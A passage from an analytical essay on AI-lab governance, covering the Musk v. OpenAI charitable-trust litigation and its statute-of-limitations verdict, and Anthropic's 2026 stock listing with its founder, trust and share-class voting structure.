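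Whether donors can sue is a harder question. OpenAI argued that someone who sets up a charitable trust cannot enforce it. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, supports that view, but the 2012 edition lists such a person among those who may sue. Gonzalez Rogers followed the later edition. She also relied on a 2005 California case about a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university never hired anyone qualified to fill it, and the court let the donor sue. OpenAI still had a reasonable argument, because Gonzalez Rogers cited no decision in which California's Supreme Court adopted the 2012 wording on donors.

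Musk had also given his money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction and no longer legally own the money. OpenAI argued that this meant Musk had given up any interest in it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so.

A donor with standing must still prove that a trust exists. A gift creates a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk testified that he had attached terms to his gifts, requiring that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source. OpenAI replied that he had only supported its general work. Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial.

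### The refusal of a preliminary injunction

Musk first sued in a state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024, for breach of contract. He withdrew that suit in June without explanation, according to Fortune (2025), and filed the federal case on August 5. By November it contained 26 claims. Zilis and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined as plaintiffs, and Microsoft was now a defendant. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had not answered his request to join as a plaintiff. Bonta declined to join in April 2025.

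OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control, and Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to block the change until trial. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on March 4, 2025. She found no contract or gift document, only emails. In September 2017 Musk had written that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up", which was too low for an injunction.

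Her other findings favoured Musk. She found that if a trust existed, stopping a breach would serve the public interest, and briefly holding OpenAI to its existing structure would be fair because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using public money, here in the form of tax deductions, to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, considered the ruling a win for Musk, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025).

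The judge also offered a trial that autumn on the conversion. Two months after the offer, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The prospect of an early trial may have added to the pressure on the company.

### Which claims survived

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) narrowed the case further on May 1 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She had already set aside most of the antitrust claims for a later phase. The table covers the main claims about OpenAI's mission.

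| Claim | What Musk had to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | A contract in words | The judge dismissed it because emails from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to one |
| Implied contract | An agreement that the parties' conduct revealed | It survived, but Musk had to choose and kept unjust enrichment instead |
| False advertising | OpenAI's public statements misled him | The judge dismissed it because he had helped write them |
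| Self-dealing and breach of directors' duties | He could sue on the nonprofit's behalf | The judge dismissed it because he was no longer a member |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI's leaders deceived him or abused his trust | The judge sent both to trial, but Musk dropped them |
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave for a specific purpose that OpenAI then abandoned | The jury found it too late |
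| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | The jury found it too late |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Microsoft knew of a breach and helped | The jury did not decide it |

*2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Musk dropped the fraud claims on April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection. The jury would no longer have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to him. The evidence on that question included Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive. Brockman and OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

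In April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief supporting the case from twelve former OpenAI employees. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots and gave personal accounts of Altman's conduct. Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. She did not decide whether the employees were right. They would have had to give such evidence as witnesses, so that OpenAI could cross-examine them. They also could not easily have sued on their own, since section 5233 does not list former employees among those who may sue.

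### What the documents showed about OpenAI's investors

The lawsuit made public some terms that OpenAI had kept confidential. The January 2026 order lists Microsoft's profit caps as undisputed facts. The caps were $20 billion on the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion from 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion from 2023. They add up to $92 billion, which matches the return in Microsoft's 2023 memo. The order mentions the 20% yearly increase only for the 2023 investment.

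An OpenAI witness also put the partnership's profit cap "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after that cap was met. The earlier comparison of the nonprofit's old and new terms assumed caps of $1 trillion. If all the caps totaled only $250 billion and did not rise each year, the old terms would have paid the nonprofit more than its 26% stake once OpenAI was worth about $340 billion. It is unclear from the order whether the witness's figure included later investors, so the total may have been much higher.

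After creating the for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI had also moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all its employees to it. Musk argued that OpenAI's announcements had hidden this transfer and that the cap was "illusory". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the transfer or the cap.

The claim against Microsoft matters to other investors in charity-controlled companies. In 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". A 2022 document about OpenAI's restructuring listed removing the nonprofit from formal control as a goal. Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured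 it by contract that their deals breached no obligation to anyone else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never raised such a concern with him.

Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence was strong enough for a jury. By her reasoning, an investor that knowingly helps a charity break its promises to donors may have to pay, and a contractual assurance might not end the case before trial.

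### The verdict and the time limit

The jury was advisory. Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision and hear separate arguments about remedies, as Fortune (2026) explained before the trial. Reports differ on how much money Musk wanted. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) gives a figure of $150 billion. In April, Musk had asked the court to direct any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit and remove Altman from its board.

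On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that the statute of limitations barred both claims. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding that day and dismissed the claims "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reports. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk won no damages and no change to OpenAI's structure or leadership.

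The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The dates depend on when Musk sued. The first is three years before he filed the federal case, and the second is two years before it, the limit that Gonzalez Rogers had applied to unjust enrichment. The third is presumably for the claim against Microsoft, which he added in November 2024.

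The limitations period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Several documents supported OpenAI's argument that Musk sued too late. Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him too little for him to understand the extent of the change before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

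The verdict is reasonable on that evidence, but it makes it hard for donors to know when to sue. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. Gonzalez Rogers showed some sympathy with this problem in May 2025, when she declined to dismiss the fraud claim as late, reasoning that Altman's 2019 email concerned a new for-profit company and not the nonprofit at the centre of Musk's complaint. When a charity changes in small steps, each step may look too minor to justify a lawsuit, but a donor who waits for a decisive step may miss the deadline to sue.

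Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what a person knew and when. OpenAI could also argue again on appeal that donors have no standing, and if it won on that point, future plaintiffs might lose the ruling that helps them most.

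### Did it matter that Musk was a competitor?

OpenAI called Musk's suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Its lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding xAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued it never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and could not build advanced AI without large investments.

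Some evidence supports the charge about his motives. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. In February 2025, while he was asking the court to forbid OpenAI from transferring its assets, he and other investors offered to buy all of those assets for $97.4 billion. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the offer weakened his claim of irreparable harm. OpenAI also raised the defence of "unclean hands", under which a court can refuse some remedies to a plaintiff who has acted wrongly in the same matter. It cited Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not reach that defence.

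Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". Musk's request that damages go to the nonprofit weakens part of OpenAI's charge against him, because he would not have kept the money. But his company xAI would have gained if the case had disrupted OpenAI's leadership or fundraising.

In her March 2025 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers kept Musk's motives separate from whether OpenAI was serving its charitable purpose. That seems right, since a competitor can have a selfish reason to report a real breach. His motives would have mattered more if the case had reached remedies, because a rival may ask for the order that hurts the charity most instead of the one that best serves its purpose. However, few people without a commercial interest could afford to take OpenAI and Microsoft to trial.

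### What later plaintiffs could use

No other lawsuit by an investor, employee or public body appears to have relied on an AI developer's mission terms. The venture firms that considered suing OpenAI's directors in 2023 are not known to have done so. xAI has appealed the dismissal of another case against OpenAI, but that case concerns trade secrets.

A donor could cite the January 2026 order on standing, including for gifts through a donor-advised fund, though other judges need not follow it. The donor would have a much stronger case with a signed document naming a specific purpose, and would be wise to sue soon after the first sign of a breach. Another donor might argue that the October 2025 recapitalisation was a new breach with its own time limit, since it happened after Musk sued. OpenAI would presumably reply that it only continued a change that had been public since 2019.

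Neither side can cite the verdict as a ruling on the mission. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI could lawfully move its staff and technology into a for-profit company, or whether investors had gained at the charity's expense. It also did not decide what could be claimed by the attorneys general, who enforce the public's interest in the charity and do not depend on the terms of Musk's gifts.

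Suing as a donor would not work against Anthropic, which has raised its money from investors and has never been a charity. People who want to enforce its mission would need to rely on its stockholders' rights or the Trust.

Even a complete victory for Musk would have done little to prevent a hasty release of the power-grid model. He claimed that OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit and open its technology, but a nonprofit could also release a model recklessly. An open-source condition could even increase the danger if it required OpenAI to publish a model that helps people attack power grids. The founders had agreed in 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk did not sue on that promise, and Gonzalez Rogers kept the question of whether AI threatens human survival out of the trial. A donor who wanted to enforce safety would have to make it a condition of the gift, for example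 by paying for outside tests that OpenAI must complete before each release.

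## Anthropic's stock-market listing, 2026

Anthropic has never had donors, so its investors depend on the rights that come with their stock. Public investors could read about those rights in its prospectus. The company submitted a draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, 2026, and amended it privately five times. It published the prospectus on October 26 and added most of the missing financial figures on November 2, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

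Anthropic calls its structure "novel" on the cover page. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters Anthropic puts to its stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
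| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The Class N holders include Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million of these shares, roughly a twentieth of the company. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, but they give the fund no say in how Anthropic is run.

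The Trust's share of the board is four of the seven seats, one of which was still vacant in early October. This does not give the trustees direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

The Trust's membership changed again in October, when the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined. Lichtenberg lists four trustees (Stubbs, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke) and counts the fifth seat as empty, so Cuéllar, who joined in January, had apparently left. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stubbs advises the government on national security, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety.

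### What a large investor can and cannot vote on

However many Class A shares exist, their holders divide 49.9% of the general vote among themselves. A fund that owned 10% of all Class A stock would have

$$0.10 \times 49.9\% = 4.99\%$$

of the general vote and no vote on the Trust's directors. Buying that much would be very expensive. Each co-founder kept about 240 million Class A shares after the offering, or 3.2% of the class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The whole class therefore has about 7.5 billion shares, and a tenth of it would have cost roughly $62 billion at the offer price.

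The seven co-founders' personal shares carry a further 11.2% of the general vote, 1.6% each. If all seven vote the same way, they and Founder LLC together have 61.3%, leaving 38.7% for all other Class A holders. Anthropic tells investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

In the case of the power-grid model, investors angry about a nine-month delay could not vote out any director without the founders' help. They could sell their shares, and those with at least $2 million of stock could sue the board for giving too little weight to their returns.

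### How the founders decide

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, a special share was important to Anthropic's seven founders because they had split the company almost evenly, and their modest stakes would have given them a limited voice once public investors arrived. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they all do so and the recipients vote independently, the founders' personal shares will fall from about 22% of Class A to about 4.5%, but Founder LLC's share will still carry 50.1% of the vote.

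Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own, and a majority normally decides how the Class F share votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need a higher threshold. The founders can still vote their own Class A shares differently. Four founders can therefore win an ordinary stockholder vote even if the other three and every outside investor oppose them, but Amodei cannot win one alone.

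If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally copies the way Class A holders vote, subject to a quorum. Suppose the founders deadlock over a proposal and 60% of the Class A votes favour it. The Class F share then splits 60 to 40 as well, and the proposal passes with

$$0.60 \times 49.9\% + 0.60 \times 50.1\% = 60\%.$$

Public investors have real influence over the general vote only when the founders disagree.

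Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in Founder LLC. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. Founders can sometimes also keep the votes on stock they give away. Amodei, for example, holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds.

### What happens as founders leave

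The Class F share keeps its full voting weight when a founder leaves, so each departure gives the remaining founders more power. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When it ends, about 18 months after the number fell below three, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews. The dissolution of Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

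Class A holders would then elect the directors the Trust does not choose. Anthropic's board would be staggered, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Newmark and Buckmaster used a staggered board to keep eBay's candidate off craigslist's board. If the three seats open to investors were spread evenly across the groups, investors could fill one a year. After three years they would hold only three of the seven seats, because the Trust keeps its right to elect the majority.

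Founder LLC also has, by itself, the majority of votes that Delaware requires by default for Anthropic to stop being a PBC. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a stricter rule, only the board could stop founders who wanted to make this change. Normally the Trust's four directors could refuse to propose it. With one of their seats empty, however, the board could split three to three and the chief executive's tie-breaking vote could then decide, so a vacancy that lasts for months weakens the mission's protection.

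### Founders and employees against the Trust

The cover page does not rule out someone overruling the Trust. Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, and that Class E stock votes only on "certain limited matters", which the page does not list. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

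The thresholds that Stein-Perlman found for November 2025, one of which was 85% of all voting power, cannot explain that conclusion. The founders, voting together, now have 61.3% of the general vote and employees' Class E shares carry none of it, so the founders would need outside investors to reach 85%. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic must have given Class F and Class E a separate route. An earlier report fits this reading. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that employees' stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. A tie-breaker implies a dispute between two other parties, presumably the founders and the Trust.

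The two groups can therefore probably override the Trust, but the size of the majority they would need is unconfirmed. An override would be much harder if nearly all employees had to agree than if half were enough. Even a very high threshold might not protect the trustees in a crisis, since 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in November 2023.

People who earlier debated the Trust's strength assumed that investors would overrule it, but an override of this kind would give that power to founders and employees. They may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they also own a great deal of stock and would have made most of the decisions the Trust might want to reverse. If the trustees appointed directors to stop Anthropic's management from releasing the power-grid model early, the managers and their staff could overrule the trustees.

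Investors may also keep some power over the Trust through its trust agreement. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the terms of the Class T share.

Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its end, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by Reuters. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these impose only the balancing duty.

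Reuters describes no new body to take over the Trust's seats. Presumably the general vote would fill them, so Founder LLC would choose the whole board while it lasts, and Class A holders would choose it afterwards. In either case, only those with a financial stake could vote on the directors.

### Notice, permission and duty in the prospectus

Anthropic gives investors many warnings about its mission and structure. It wrote in a draft seen by Reuters that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and could lower the value of Class A stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC. Outlook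 India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic told investors AI-assisted research could make its models more capable faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

The table classifies the main terms and compares them with OpenAI's warning that investors should view their money in the spirit of a donation.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind | Closest term in OpenAI's paperwork |
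|---|---|---|
| Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote | Notice | The nonprofit's board controls the company |
| Decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term | Notice | The company may never make a profit |
| The mission may lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities | Notice of a permission that PBC law gives | The company has no obligation to make a profit |
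| The Trust's and the founders' interests may differ from investors' | Notice | None |
| Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | Notice | None |
| Directors must balance returns, the people affected and the public benefit | Duty | The mission comes before any obligation to make a profit |
| The public-benefit provisions still apply if Class T stock changes hands | Duty | None |

Buyers of Class A stock are legally much closer to ordinary stockholders than to donors. They have signed no profit waiver like the one OpenAI's investors accepted, and their returns are not capped. Anthropic's directors still owe them a duty to weigh those returns.

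After *eBay v. Newmark*, the warning about long-term interests would be awkward for an ordinary Delaware corporation, but a PBC can give it safely.

The notices mainly protect Anthropic under US securities law, which lets investors sue when a prospectus is misleading on a point that matters to them. An investor who loses money because Anthropic held back a dangerous model will struggle to claim deception, because the notices warned that this might happen. But they also help Anthropic if it recklessly releases a model that causes a disaster, since the company can point out that it told investors its safety measures might fall behind.

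Securities law could give the mission some indirect support. If Anthropic described its safeguards falsely, investors could sue and recover what they lost on the shares. People harmed in other ways, such as by a power outage, would get nothing from the suit, and Anthropic could avoid such a suit by describing weak safeguards honestly.

### What Anthropic committed to do for safety

Under the terms in the prospectus, Anthropic's directors can be as cautious as they like, but they are required to exercise very little caution. The balancing duty is the main legal commitment. The company also has a board committee on safety and risk, whose members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to Reuters. Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis and has experience holding back products until they pass trials. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, the committee has no reported power to stop a release.

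Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei promised in September. According to Mowshowitz, it will not unilaterally slow its development of more powerful models and thinks any slowdown must be industry-wide. There is a reasonable argument for this position, since a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But it also gives investors no reason to expect a long pause unless competitors agree to one.

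Mowshowitz is more troubled by what the company plans to do with its lead. He describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Such a plan could shorten the time available for safety work, a danger Anthropic describes in its own warning about capabilities and safety measures. He also objects that the company plays down the risk to human survival and its willingness to pay for safety.

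A prospectus is a poor place to look for promises, though, because lawyers write it to reduce liability. Mowshowitz himself calls most such filings boilerplate. Anthropic may intend to do much more for safety than it told investors, but neither the Trust nor a stockholder can enforce an intention that the company left out of the prospectus.

### The case for founder control and the case against it

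Anthropic justifies giving its founders a majority of the general vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. Anthropic writes that its culture treats capability and safety as reinforcing each other. The voting arrangement spreads power more widely than the usual founder's share does. The Straits Times contrasts it with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

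Large investors have opposed unequal voting for years. The Straits Times notes that some visionary chief executives created enormous value but still hurt their companies by ignoring investors. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls its votes, agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after resisting stockholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. This example suggests that investors sometimes push for more caution, and that a founder who controls the votes can ignore them. Anthropic's outside stockholders would be just as powerless if they thought the company was moving too fast.

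Because the Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent committee for nominations and governance. That requirement is meant to keep executives from choosing their own supervisors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The practical effect may be modest, since the Trust still chooses the directors it elects.

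The trustees may not own any equity, but the directors they elect may, and two of those directors showed interest in the offering. A donor-advised fund set up by Reed Hastings expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, and Financial Express reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's shares. Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee, presumably would profit from his, though PBC law does not treat owning stock as a conflict in itself.

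Founder LLC's votes protect Anthropic from investors and unwanted buyers. The company acknowledged that they make a hostile takeover harder, UA.News reports, and it has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. The cover page attaches no duty to those votes, so the founders' 50.1% would equally protect a later decision by them to put winning ahead of safety.

### What investors paid

On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had marketed. It sold 956.4 million shares and the founders sold 23.6 million, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Together the sales raised

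$$980\text{ million} \times \$83 \approx \$81.3\text{ billion},$$

the largest stock-market listing ever. A private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others added $26 billion. Demand was nearly seven times the number of shares available. The price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had yet to issue. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price.

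These results show that investors would accept the terms at $83 a share. They weaken OpenAI's December 2024 claim that investors providing this much capital need conventional equity and less unusual structures. Anthropic's shares carry conventional returns but unusual voting rights, and investors still bought them. Buyers seem to mind unusual control much less than a limit on their profits. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen their terms on the grounds that its structure was making a listing difficult. Anthropic's sale makes such a request harder to justify.

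Nobody can tell from the price how much the mission terms cost Anthropic, because there was no identical company without them to compare it with. Investors were also buying very fast growth, with revenue up 45% in the third quarter alone. Many investors already accept shares with weak voting rights. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whom Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, but the founders of most of those companies wanted roughly what their investors wanted.

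There are also reasons to treat the demand figure with caution. Investors who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to ask for more, and Anthropic's bankers had told investors that existing backers would have priority. Investors also expected the stock to join major indexes quickly, so some may have bought it ahead of index funds that would have to buy it.

Above all, the mission had not yet cost these buyers anything. Danone's shareholders approved its mission status with 99% of the vote, but within months some of them turned against its chief executive. Anthropic's public investors have accepted a warning that the company might delay a valuable product, but they could react quite differently to an actual delay.

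Investors could not vote the board out, but the company's financial commitments could still put pressure on it, because Anthropic has to keep selling to meet them. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Its total contractual obligations are $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review.

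For now the listing has reduced that pressure. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it, by Mowshowitz's figures, and the two share sales brought in roughly $105 billion more before fees:

$$\frac{\$131\text{ billion} + \$105\text{ billion}}{\$70\text{ billion}} \approx 3.4\text{ years}$$

of computing commitments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. It could afford to hold the power-grid model back for nine months. That will be harder later in the decade, when the commitments grow and Anthropic may need to raise money again.

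### Amodei's pledge

On the day trading began, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure. Anthropic made a much weaker commitment in its prospectus, where it told investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, which leaves it equally free to pursue them. Amodei's pledge appears in no known charter term or contract, so no one could sue to enforce it. The trustees could still hold him to it informally through their choice of directors, who can dismiss him.

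The pledge also does not define business pressure. Amodei could easily resist a fund manager who wanted higher quarterly profits, since the manager has no useful vote. Competition is harder to resist, because Anthropic believes it must stay at the frontier both to survive and to influence how AI develops. Amodei could release the power-grid model early to keep up with a rival and sincerely believe he had done it for the mission.

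A few days before the listing, Amodei repeated advice he had received: "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth." An inflated price makes later disappointment worse for employees as well as investors. Amodei's own remaining stake was worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, so a delay that lowered the shares by 1% would cost him about $200 million on paper, although he has promised most of that stock to charity.
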